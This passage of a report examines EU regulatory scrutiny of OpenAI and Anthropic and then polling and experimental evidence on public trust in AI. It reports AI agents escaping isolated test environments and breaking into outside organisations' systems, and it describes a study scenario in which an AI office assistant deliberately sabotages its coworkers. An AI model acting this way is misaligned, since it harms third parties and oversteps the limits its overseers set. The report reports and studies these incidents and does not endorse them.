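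The incidents may not fully explain the Commission's requests to AI companies, and it might have asked some of the same questions even if no agent had left a test. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure and three days after Anthropic's first, so it could not have sent such requests after earlier failures. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

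On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only asked for information so far and was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission also wants to know whether the agents entered the systems of any organisation based in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

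### Whether the AI Act covers a test

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the break-ins because they happened during tests. If they are right, the Commission could not punish a company under this law for an agent that attacked outsiders during such a test, although the company might still be liable under other laws.

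The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could instead count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Act's wording gives this argument some support. It requires developers of the most powerful models to address systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. A developer could hardly do that if the duty applied only after release.

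The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. This definition fits the UK institute's tests, which deliberately included internet access, somewhat better than it fits an accidental escape from tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep isolated.

The exemption would be weaker in the Philadelphia case because Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so its task was not a pre-release test. But a false tip that went to spam is far from the large-scale harm that the Act's rules for powerful models mainly address. The Commission's reported questions are about the break-ins.

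### The cost of reporting oneself

A company that reports a failure helps regulators understand a danger they might not have known about, and gives people a reason to think it is acting in good faith. It also gives regulators a dated, signed account that they can use against the company. For example, an investigator looking for a poor risk assessment could start with Anthropic's September report, which described the company's own models as reckless and said that testing before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment.

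Companies are more tempted to hide an incident when discovery is less likely. Suppose that reporting an incident does a company 10 units of harm through legal fees, investigations and bad press, and that getting caught hiding it does 50. If silence does no other harm, it has the lower expected harm whenever the chance of discovery is below one in five. Two of the organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing, which suggests that the chance can be low. Outside evaluators, employees and victims who check their own records all make discovery more likely, and a legal duty to report increases the harm to a company caught hiding an incident.

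Enforcement could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth incident by going back through its records. A company that never searches has nothing to report and may appear safer. If investigators pursue only the companies that publish their incidents, they will reward companies for not searching. The Commission's broader requests to other developers reduce this problem, provided that it checks their answers.

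If companies were immune from penalties for anything they reported, a developer could run careless tests and protect itself by promptly publishing a blog post. A regulator could instead reduce the penalty when a company discloses an incident promptly and fully, while still punishing the carelessness behind it. The regulator would need to judge how complete the disclosure was, and both companies' first accounts turned out to be incomplete.

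One company's openness can also encourage others. OpenAI's publication prompted Anthropic's review, and Axios reports that in the following weeks Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. In September OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more cases from the previous six months (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*).

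The Commission's new powers do not seem to have stopped either company from making disclosures so far. OpenAI published its six cases after the powers took effect, and Anthropic published its assessment of the UK tests on 23 October, nine days after news of the Commission's requests. But neither company had yet faced a formal investigation or a fine. What they disclose after an investigation opens will be better evidence of whether enforcement makes them more guarded.

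## Whether public opinion of AI moved

By July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Americans had been reading about AI failures for years. Yet about half were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in the summer of 2023. Concern had risen steeply between ChatGPT's release and that summer, and it is still rising among young adults.

### Pew's six surveys

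Since 2021, Pew has asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The dates and percentages below come from Pew Research Center (2026).

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Change, in points | Margin of error for the change | In the news since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
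| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | | | |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | +1 | About 2 | ChatGPT's release, 12 days earlier |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | +14 | 2.0 | Bard's telescope error; Bing's Sydney |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | −1 | 2.1 | Gemini's images; glue on pizza |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | −1 | 2.3 | Garcia lawsuit; GPT-4o's flattery; Grok on "white genocide" |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | +2 | 2.4 | Grok's praise of Hitler; Raine lawsuit; Grok's sexualised images |

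A survey's margin of error is how far its result could easily be from the true figure because the pollster questioned only a sample of people. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2023) gives a margin of 1.4 points for the December 2022 survey of 11,004 people, and the 2023 sample was about as large. *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.6 points for a sample about the size of those in 2024 and 2025. The June 2026 survey of 3,488 people had a margin of 1.8 points.

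A change between two surveys has a larger margin of error than either survey, because both results could be off. To estimate it, you square the two margins, add them and take the square root. For 2025 and 2026, that gives √(1.6² + 1.8²), or 2.4 points. Concern rose by 2 points, so chance alone could explain the rise. The 14-point jump between 2022 and 2023 is seven times its margin, and it is the only change between consecutive surveys that is clearly larger than sampling error.

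These margins cover only sampling error. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) warns that question wording and practical difficulties can also bias a poll. Pew changed its question after 2021, when it referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", and added some telephone interviews to its online surveys after June 2024. Neither change happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so neither can explain the jump.

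The timing doesn't fit the idea that failures drive concern about AI. Concern rose sharply in a period when the best-known failures were a wrong answer about a telescope and a search engine that produced messages declaring love for a journalist. It then stayed level while Grok generated millions of sexualised images and AI companies faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

The later failures may still have had an effect. These surveys could easily miss a shift of two percent of US adults, which is more than five million people. Someone who was already more concerned than excited and became more worried would give Pew the same answer as before. Failures may also have raised concern while good experiences with chatbots lowered it. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026, although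 Pew reworded that question in the last year.

### What else happened before August 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Virtualization Review's *AI in the Workplace* (2023) points out that Pew's December survey took place less than two weeks later, well before the release of the more capable GPT-4. So most respondents had had little time to try ChatGPT or hear much about it. The 2022 figure roughly measures opinion before ChatGPT, and the 2023 figure measures opinion eight months after its launch.

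During those months, Microsoft and Google also released rival chatbots, and in July seven AI developers agreed on voluntary safety commitments with the White House. Fox News linked the rise in concern to greater awareness and use of AI, and to worries about jobs, human control and the speed of development. Sydney and Bard's telescope error may have contributed, but a survey in December and another in August can't separate their effect from everything else.

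The share of people who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26 to 33 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*. But this alone cannot explain the jump in concern. In December 2022, concern was lower among people who had heard a lot (31 percent) than among those who had heard a little (39 percent). If some people had moved from the second group to the first and adopted its views, concern would have fallen slightly. Instead it rose by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. What people heard, or what they made of it, must have changed too. That change is consistent with alarm at a program that could suddenly write essays, but also with a reaction to Sydney.

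*What does the American public really think of AI?* (2024), a phys.org article, describes work by Jones and Skiena that compared representative samples from 2021 and 2023 and found a shift in Americans' views. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) also repeated a 2021 survey in the spring of 2023. Such comparisons can confirm that opinion changed, but they can't separate the effect of the early chatbot failures from that of ChatGPT's release, because both happened between the survey dates.

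### Opposite changes by age

Pew's overall result stayed level after 2023 because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the answers down by age and reports how many people in each group expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

| Age | More concerned, 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 |
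|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Among adults under 30, concern has risen by 13 points since 2023 and by 24 points since 2021. Among those aged 50 to 64, it has fallen by 12 points since 2023. Pew gives the margins of error for age groups only on request, but they are wider than the margin for the whole sample. If 500 of the people in the 2026 survey were under 30, that group's margin was almost 5 points. All three changes are still too large to attribute to chance.

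Part of that rise may come from new people entering the group rather than from people changing their minds. More than a third of the adults who were under 30 in June 2026 had been too young for the survey in November 2021, and the oldest members of the 2021 group had since turned 30.

Young adults' concern rose from 39 percent in August 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025 and 55 percent in June 2026. Grok's worst failures and the lawsuits over Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine date from those two years, so the timing fits an effect of failures better for young adults than for adults as a whole. But concern fell among people in their fifties, who could read the same news. Among adults aged 30 to 49, who also use chatbots often, it rose by only 4 points in the same two years, so heavier chatbot use does not easily explain why young adults would have reacted more strongly.

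Fear for jobs is a plausible rival explanation. The share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 12 points between 2024 and 2026, more than in any other age group. People at the start of their careers have the most years of work to lose. But this explanation fails for people aged 50 to 64, whose concern about AI dropped by 9 points even though the share expecting job losses rose slightly.

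### Why Gallup's figures fell and rose again

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans each year whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The share answering "more harm" fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Pew's figure barely changed over the same years.

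Pew asks how people feel about AI's growing presence in daily life, while Gallup asks them to judge AI's overall effect, so a person's answer to one can change while their answer to the other stays the same. For example, a teacher might have told Gallup in 2023 that AI did more harm than good because her students used it to cheat. By 2025, if she also used it to plan lessons, she might tell Gallup that the harm and the good were about equal, but still tell Pew that AI's spread worried her more than it excited her.

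More people also chose the middle answer in Gallup's 2026 poll than in Pew's. Gallup found that 52 percent thought AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while Pew found that 37 percent were equally concerned and excited about it. Many people evidently think AI does as much good as harm but are still more concerned than excited.

Because Gallup's figure dipped, the trend depends on the starting year. The share answering "more harm" rose 8 points from 2025 to 2026, a year that included Grok's praise of Hitler and the Raine lawsuit, but it was no higher in 2026 than in 2023. The rise since 2025 could easily be mistaken for evidence that those failures changed people's minds, though neither comparison identifies a cause.

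Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans in 2026 trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. This question measures public trust more closely than Pew's question about concern, but it covers any business that uses AI, including banks and shops, not just the companies that make chatbots. If each year's sample had only 1,000 people, the margin of error for a change between years would be about 4.4 points. An 8-point change would exceed that margin, but a 4-point fall would need larger samples to stand out from chance. Gallup itself calls the decline in trust "not a large" one.

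Gallup and Pew both found that young adults have become more negative about AI. Among adults under 30, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 36 to 47 percent in a year, and the share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29 to 41 percent. Because the two pollsters asked different questions, the shift is unlikely to be a result of how the questions were worded.

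### After the agent break-ins

Pew's latest survey ended three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had published their reports. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

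Pew had found almost the same in February, when 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly. The two results are hard to compare because Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Without the unsure respondents, Pew's share rises to 75 percent. Depending on how those people would have answered the AP-NORC question, the proportion who think AI is moving too fast might have risen, fallen or stayed the same, so the similar results don't show that the break-ins made no difference.

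About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe the risk of AI escaping that control as an increasingly pressing concern, as one might expect after agents had left their test environments. However, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers. A Minnesota truck driver told them he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. YouGov's net trust scores were negative or neutral for every US industry, which suggests that Americans' wariness also extends well beyond these issues.

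### The same jump in other countries

Since 2022, the polling company Ipsos has asked people in many countries whether products that use AI make them nervous. The share who said yes rose from 39 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. It was again 52 percent in the 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, which Stanford HAI describes. The list of countries has changed, so small differences mean little, but the pattern resembles Pew's, with a large jump between 2022 and 2023 and then a plateau. This makes purely American explanations for the US jump less convincing. ChatGPT became available in much of the world at once, although news of Sydney also spread internationally.

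People can become more nervous about a product while seeing more use in it. The share of people in these countries who said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52 percent in 2022 to 59 percent in 2025, with increases of 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain.

Attitudes to regulators vary more than attitudes to the technology. Only 31 percent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54 percent and a high of 81 percent in Singapore. The chatbots that failed were available in many of these countries, so the failures alone can't explain these differences. Ipsos also finished its 2025 interviews on 4 April, before GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's antisemitic posts, so its figures don't include any reaction to them.

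### Privacy and party politics

Concern about privacy, like concern about jobs, is a rival explanation for Americans' views of AI. In February 2026, 71 percent told Pew that AI would make their personal information less secure, and only 3 percent expected it to become more secure. In August 2023, 53 percent told Pew that AI did more to hurt than to help people keep their information private. The two questions differ too much to show a trend, but the answers show that many people had a reason to distrust AI that didn't depend on any chatbot scandal.

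Party politics has affected some answers. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59 percent in both August 2024 and February 2026, but it fell from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans and rose from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats, counting people who lean toward each party. Lack of confidence in government regulation of AI changed more, falling from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rising from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats, which made Democrats the less confident party.

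Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 is a better explanation than chatbot failures for why one party became more confident and the other less so, especially in the answers about government. A chatbot failure would not normally move the parties in opposite directions. Some failures may have had partisan effects, since conservatives were the angriest about Gemini's images and Democrats have more reason to dislike Musk, but those would be very hard to separate from the effects of a change of president.

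### An experiment with news about AI

Unlike a series of surveys, an experiment that randomly assigns what people read can show whether the reading changed their answers, because the groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) ran such an experiment with 1,491 US adults in March and April 2024.

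Each person read three short news extracts, one each about language, medicine and personal relationships. The 744 people in the AI group read about the GPT models, a program that detects cervical cancer, and companion chatbots such as Replika. The other 747 read about non-AI research on how babies learn language from rhythm, a possible treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love. After each extract, people rated their trust in "this innovation/advance" on a five-point scale.

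The AI group gave lower ratings on all three subjects. The gap was 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for relationships. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary. The average reader in the AI group gave a lower rating than roughly 77 percent of the science readers for language, 59 percent for medicine and 89 percent for relationships.

Nikolova and Angrisani also asked people whether the extracts made them afraid or excited, whether they understood the advance, and whether they thought it could benefit humanity. These reactions statistically accounted for about 90 percent of the gap in medicine but only 46 percent in language. Fear mattered most for language, excitement for medicine, and expected benefit for relationships. But people reported these reactions along with their trust, so some may have felt afraid because they distrusted the technology,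 rather than the reverse.

The experiment does not show that news about AI reduces trust in AI. The two groups rated different things, and people may trust a product that imitates a girlfriend less than a finding about hormones, regardless of what they have read. Nobody rated the AI advances without reading about them, so there is no baseline for measuring a fall in trust. None of the extracts was about a failure. Google had paused Gemini's generation of images of people two weeks before the experiment began, but people who had heard about that were equally likely to be in either group.

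The experiment does show that people can trust AI less than other science even when the news about it is good. In Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, Nikolova and Angrisani note that most news coverage of AI is neutral. Low trust in a survey is therefore not evidence that a scandal caused it. To test the effect of failures directly, researchers could give one group a report of a chatbot's failure and another a neutral report about the same chatbot, then ask both groups how much they trust AI in general. That would measure the immediate effect of reading the report, but not how many people come across such news in ordinary life.

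### Isolating the effect of one failure

To measure how a real failure changed public opinion, researchers would need interviews from just before and just after the news broke, and a comparison group. Suppose a pollster asks every day about two chatbots, and one of them has a widely reported failure. Over the next week, trust in that chatbot falls from 40 to 33 percent, while trust in the other falls from 40 to 38 percent. If trust in both would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the first chatbot would have lost two points anyway, and the failure caused the other five. If the failure also reduced trust in the second chatbot, its effect on the first was larger than five points.

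Such a study would be expensive. To detect a 3-point effect with separate samples for each chatbot before and after a failure, researchers would need about 4,300 people in each of the four samples, or 17,000 interviews in total. Interviewing the same people twice would reduce that number. The interviews would also have to be under way before the next failure, and nobody knows when that will come.

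No published study appears to have measured public opinion before and after a chatbot failure and included a comparison group. The nearest examples concern self-driving cars, and they lack a comparison group. In mid-July 2016, the consulting firm AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans about self-driving cars, six weeks after a similar survey. News that a Tesla driver had died in May while using Autopilot came out between the two surveys, on 30 June. Fortune (2016) reported that awareness of self-driving technology rose by about 10 points, while interest in riding in the cars fell by about 3. If the two samples were the same size, the 3-point fall is within the margin of error. The clearest effect of the news was greater awareness of the technology.

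The change was larger after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The American Automobile Association (AAA) found that 73 percent of US drivers were too afraid to ride in a driverless car that April, up from 63 percent in December 2017 (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident* reports that 54 percent of adults were already at least somewhat worried about driverless vehicles in May 2017, ten months before the crash.

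The 10-point rise in fear of driverless cars within weeks of a death is the strongest sign in any of these surveys that a visible failure changed public opinion, but it doesn't measure the effect of the Uber crash alone. Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* attributes the rise to both that crash and a fatal crash that March involving a Tesla on Autopilot. Fear had also been changing quickly before the crashes, and it fell 15 points in AAA's surveys between early 2017 and December of that year.

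## Whether distrust spreads and whether it lasts

Two teams have run experiments on whether a failure by one AI system makes people think worse of other AI systems. Polls about named companies offer a rough check on the experimental results.

### An algorithm's mistake in Arkansas

In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung found that people generalise an algorithm's failure more widely than a person's. They report 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total, mostly about errors in government benefits. They preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting data.

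In one study, 205 people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. In 2016, the state recalculated her needs and cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the cut and others that a person had, but the stories were otherwise the same. Participants then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to get disability benefits wrong in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for Kentucky's algorithm and 4.84 for its employee.

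That gap is 0.36 standard deviations, so the average reader of the algorithm story was more pessimistic about Kentucky than roughly 64 percent of those who read the story about a person. It was almost the same in a nationally representative US sample (0.35) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (0.34). In another study, people who did well on a 16-question quiz about AI generalised from the failure as much as people who did badly.

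Some people also expected to act on this distrust. Participants who had read about a failed algorithm in Michigan were about half a point less willing, on a seven-point scale, to apply for disability benefits if their own state used an algorithm.

The weakness of these studies is that they lack a control group that read about no failure. They only compare participants who read about an algorithm's failure with participants who read about a person's. If participants already expected algorithms to make more mistakes than people, the gap would appear even if no distrust had spread from Arkansas to Kentucky.

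Longoni and colleagues partly answered this in a later study, in which they told some participants that states hire different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. The rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. If a general dislike of algorithms explained the higher rating, this information should not have lowered it. But the text also told participants that it would be hard to group the algorithms together, which comes close to telling them how to answer.

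The gap also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help. This is weaker evidence about spillover, because a human check should catch some mistakes regardless of what happened in another state.

### A saboteur in the office

The benefits studies examined competence, while *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) examined something closer to integrity and included a neutral story for comparison.

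In the first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, which was a chatbot for some participants and a human for others. The assistant's department had an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse its late work. Its coworkers fell behind, and many were scolded. In the neutral version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and everyone carried on working.

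Participants then rated the assistant and assistants of that kind in general on how likely they were to act immorally, how likely they were to act morally, and how much moral concern they deserved. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general" instead of assistants in general.

| Group rated | Immorality rating after the neutral story (1–7) | After the sabotage | Change |
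|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, distrust spread to both chatbot assistants and human assistants, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. In the second, it spread from Ezal to AIs in general but not to humans in general. The other two measures followed the same pattern. After the sabotage, for example, the average rating of how much moral concern AIs in general deserve fell from 4.28 to 3.65, while the rating for humans did not change significantly.

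Participants started with a better opinion of AIs than of humans, and their opinion of AIs fell further after they read about the sabotage. Even then, they thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call the larger drop a double standard, but it could be reasonable. Someone who has used only two chatbots may learn more about chatbots from a bad third one than someone who has met thousands of people learns about humanity from one bad colleague.

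### Why AIs might seem alike

Both teams offer the same explanation. Psychologists have long found that people notice variety within their own group but see members of other groups as much the same. If people regard AI systems as an outside group, one system's failure seems to them like evidence about every system.

Only Longoni and colleagues tested whether people generalize from one algorithm's failure to another because they see algorithms as alike. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are, by 5.60 to 4.46 on a seven-point scale, and this difference statistically accounted for about 70 percent of the gap in expected failures. Participants gave these ratings just after predicting whether the second algorithm would fail, so some may have rated algorithms as similar to match their prediction. The study that described the algorithms as different is better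 evidence of cause, because the researchers changed participants' belief about similarity and their predictions changed too.

People may also be right to generalise. State benefits systems from different contractors may share little, but popular chatbots are trained on similar text in similar ways. OpenAI's admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations was a reason to check its rivals' chatbots for the same fault.

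Neither team showed how far distrust spreads after a real scandal. Their participants read a few sentences about an unfamiliar system and answered immediately, and neither team asked them again a month later. Outside an experiment, many people never hear about a failure, and those who do may have used the product for years or know the company for other reasons.

Distrust may spread less from one brand to another than from one algorithm to another. In a further study by Longoni and colleagues, an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits. Participants rated the likelihood of a similar failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. After a Grok scandal, people who think of Grok as an AI may therefore become warier of ChatGPT, while those who think of it as an xAI product may blame only xAI.

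### Ten brands in a daily poll

The polling company Morning Consult asks Americans every day whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) averages the net trust of ten AI brands. The average rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 in October, then fell to 8.5 in April 2026.

The table shows each brand's change over the year to April 2026. The other columns are based on answers from March and April 2026, with "a lot" and "some" counted as trust and "not much" and "not at all" as distrust. For Apple Intelligence, Laughlin gives only the yearly change, a gain of 1.2 points.

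| Brand | Net trust, spring 2026 | Change in a year, in points | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +23 | +6.0 | 47% |
| Microsoft Copilot | +21 | −0.6 | 47% |
| OpenAI | +9 | −2.2 | 44% |
| Perplexity | +8 | −5.4 | 68% |
| Meta AI | +8 | −5.0 | 32% |
| Anthropic | +8 | +1.4 | 73% |
| Character.AI | +6 | −2.5 | 64% |
| DeepSeek | 0 | −1.5 | 68% |
| xAI | about −2 | −5.5 | 80% |

Only the largest changes are likely to be real. Morning Consult interviews between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. With 1,000 interviews per brand in each April, the margin of error for the change would be about 4 points for xAI, 5 for Perplexity and 6 for Gemini. OpenAI's 2.2-point fall would be within the margin even with 5,000 interviews.

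The large share of people with no opinion makes a fall in net trust hard to interpret. Suppose 10 people in 100 trust xAI, 6 distrust it and 84 have no opinion, for a net trust of 4. After a scandal, 5 of the 84 come to distrust it. Net trust is now −1, but nobody who trusted xAI has changed their mind. Much of the damage from Grok's failures could likewise come from people who previously had no opinion. In the experiments, by contrast, everyone knew about the failing system because the researchers had just described it.

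### Where the brands depart from the experiments

xAI lost the most trust in a year when Grok praised Hitler and undressed women and children in photos. This is what one would expect if failures reduce trust in the company responsible. The other figures are harder to explain this way.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, lost almost as much trust as xAI without any comparably notorious failure. Distrust spreading from Grok is an unlikely explanation, because it should also have reached Gemini and Anthropic, and Gemini gained 6 points while Anthropic did not measurably fall. Character.AI faced several lawsuits over young people's deaths and settled some of them that year, yet it lost less than half as much trust as Perplexity. Meta AI's fall is easier to link to a publicized failure, because Meta's rules on romantic chats with children became news in August 2025.

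The ten yearly changes average −1.4 points, so if the overall figure is a simple average of the ten brands, it was about 9.9 in April 2025. It then rose another 2.2 points by October, despite Grok's antisemitic posts in July and the Raine lawsuit in August. The average may have dipped briefly in July and recovered, but it does not show lasting spillover from Grok to the rest of the industry.

Trust fell after October. Laughlin notes that the decline coincided with news of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, mental health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. In a separate Morning Consult survey, the share of adults who did not trust AI at all rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 36 percent in May 2026. A general distrust of AI, built up over several failures, could explain both changes, but so could fear of losing one's job.

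Politics explains part of the fall better than either. Democrats' average net trust in the ten brands dropped from above 12 in October to 7.4 in April, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Pew found a similar split over confidence in AI companies. The Harris Poll (2026) attributes the growing gap between the parties to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power, and to the Trump administration's embrace of AI.

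### The rise outside English-speaking countries

Over the same year, net trust in ChatGPT rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which Laughlin reports a change. It gained 11 points in Indonesia, 9.9 in India and 8.2 in Brazil. It fell by 1.4 points in the United States, 3.1 in Canada and 6.5 in Australia. ChatGPT gained 4.6 points in the United Kingdom, which does not quite fit Laughlin's description of distrust as a problem of the English-speaking world. Net trust in Gemini rose in all 15 countries, with the largest gain, 31 points, in Vietnam.

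ChatGPT is much the same product everywhere, but news coverage of it may have differed between countries. Families sued OpenAI in American courts, and their stories may have reached fewer Brazilians than Canadians. Using the product may also affect trust. In Japan, the share of people using ChatGPT rose by about 15 percentage points in the year and trust rose too, although people may have started using it because they trusted it.

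The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) suggests that many people may not hear of even a notorious AI failure. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries between 5 June and 15 July 2025. Across all six countries, 20 percent had heard of DeepSeek, and outside the US a smaller share had heard of Grok, despite frequent headlines about it. People who have not heard of Grok are unlikely to distrust other AI products because of its failures.

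The same survey found that more Britons distrusted ChatGPT than trusted it, while Morning Consult put ChatGPT's net trust in the UK at about +11, so comparing levels of trust between pollsters is unreliable.

### Readings before and after

Trust has recovered from a failure when it returns to its earlier level, whatever the reason. To show this, a poll must measure trust before the failure, record a drop soon after it, and later record a return to the earlier level. None of the four companies with the best-known failures has all three measurements.

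The longest series is the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey that scores the reputations of the 100 companies most on Americans' minds. About 325 people rate each company, so small changes may be sampling error. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for a change between two years would be about 3 points. The scores cover everything a company does, not just its AI.

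Axios (2023) ranked Google 35th for reputation, so Google must have scored below LG, which was in the top 20 with 78.8. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024), published three months after Gemini generated images of Nazis, gave Google's parent company a score of 77.6. Google's reputation therefore fell by less than 1.2 points, if at all. Perhaps there was no clear loss because people were also judging Google's search engine, maps and phones. Gemini's own net trust rose by 6 points in the year to April 2026, but without a reading from before February 2024, it is unclear whether that was a recovery.

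Three months after Sydney's strange conversations made news, Axios reported a reputation score of 79.7 for Microsoft, placing it in the top 20. The score fell to 77.5 in 2024, a change within the likely margin of error, and Chain Store Age's *Trader Joe’s, Patagonia take top spots in corporate reputation rankings* (2025) lists the company third in 2025. If Sydney harmed Microsoft's overall reputation, the effect was too small or too brief to keep the company out of the top three that year.

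OpenAI lost 5.8 points between the 2023 and 2024 polls, one of the biggest falls on the list. Axios connects this with the boardroom fight over Sam Altman in November 2023 and later controversies, not with a chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI ranked 68th in 2024 and again in 2026, after the flattery of GPT-4o and the Raine lawsuit (Axios, 2026). But Republicans rated OpenAI only 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. OpenAI's rating may have risen in one party and fallen in the other, leaving its rank unchanged. Harris also changed its scoring in 2026, although Axios reports that this altered companies' scores by only 0.1 points on average.

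xAI had lost trust by April 2026 and has shown no sign yet of regaining it. Hostility to its owner, Elon Musk, may explain the loss better than Grok's failures do. Fortune (2025) links Musk's politics to Tesla's fall from 8th place in the Harris ranking in 2021 to 95th in 2025. But *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (The Harris Poll, 2026) lists Tesla among the companies with the biggest gains over the following year. If hostility to Musk were the main reason for xAI's decline, Tesla should have kept falling too. Tesla's recovery therefore strengthens the case that Grok's failures contributed to xAI's loss of trust, though people may judge a carmaker and an AI company by different standards.

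Tesla's gain also suggests that a badly damaged reputation can improve within a year. The other big gains in 2026 went to the insurer UnitedHealth Group and the airline Southwest, which had also faced public backlash. However, a company near the bottom of a ranking has more room to rise than to fall, so some improvement is likely even if it does nothing.

### Forgetting, habit or a better product

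Trust can rise after a failure because people forget about it, because they stop thinking about it as they keep using the product, or because the product improves. If people have only forgotten, their distrust could return when the next failure is reported, while trust based on better performance should be more likely to survive it.

Gemini is the clearest candidate for the third explanation. EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of American adults who had used generative AI in the past month. The share who preferred Gemini rose 6.8 points to 18.2 percent between February and July 2026, while ChatGPT's fell 5.9 points to 33.7 percent. Users also ranked Gemini and ChatGPT as the most accurate. Google replaced Gemini's underlying model during the year that Gemini's net trust rose, so people had a reason to change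 their minds that was unrelated to the 2024 images.

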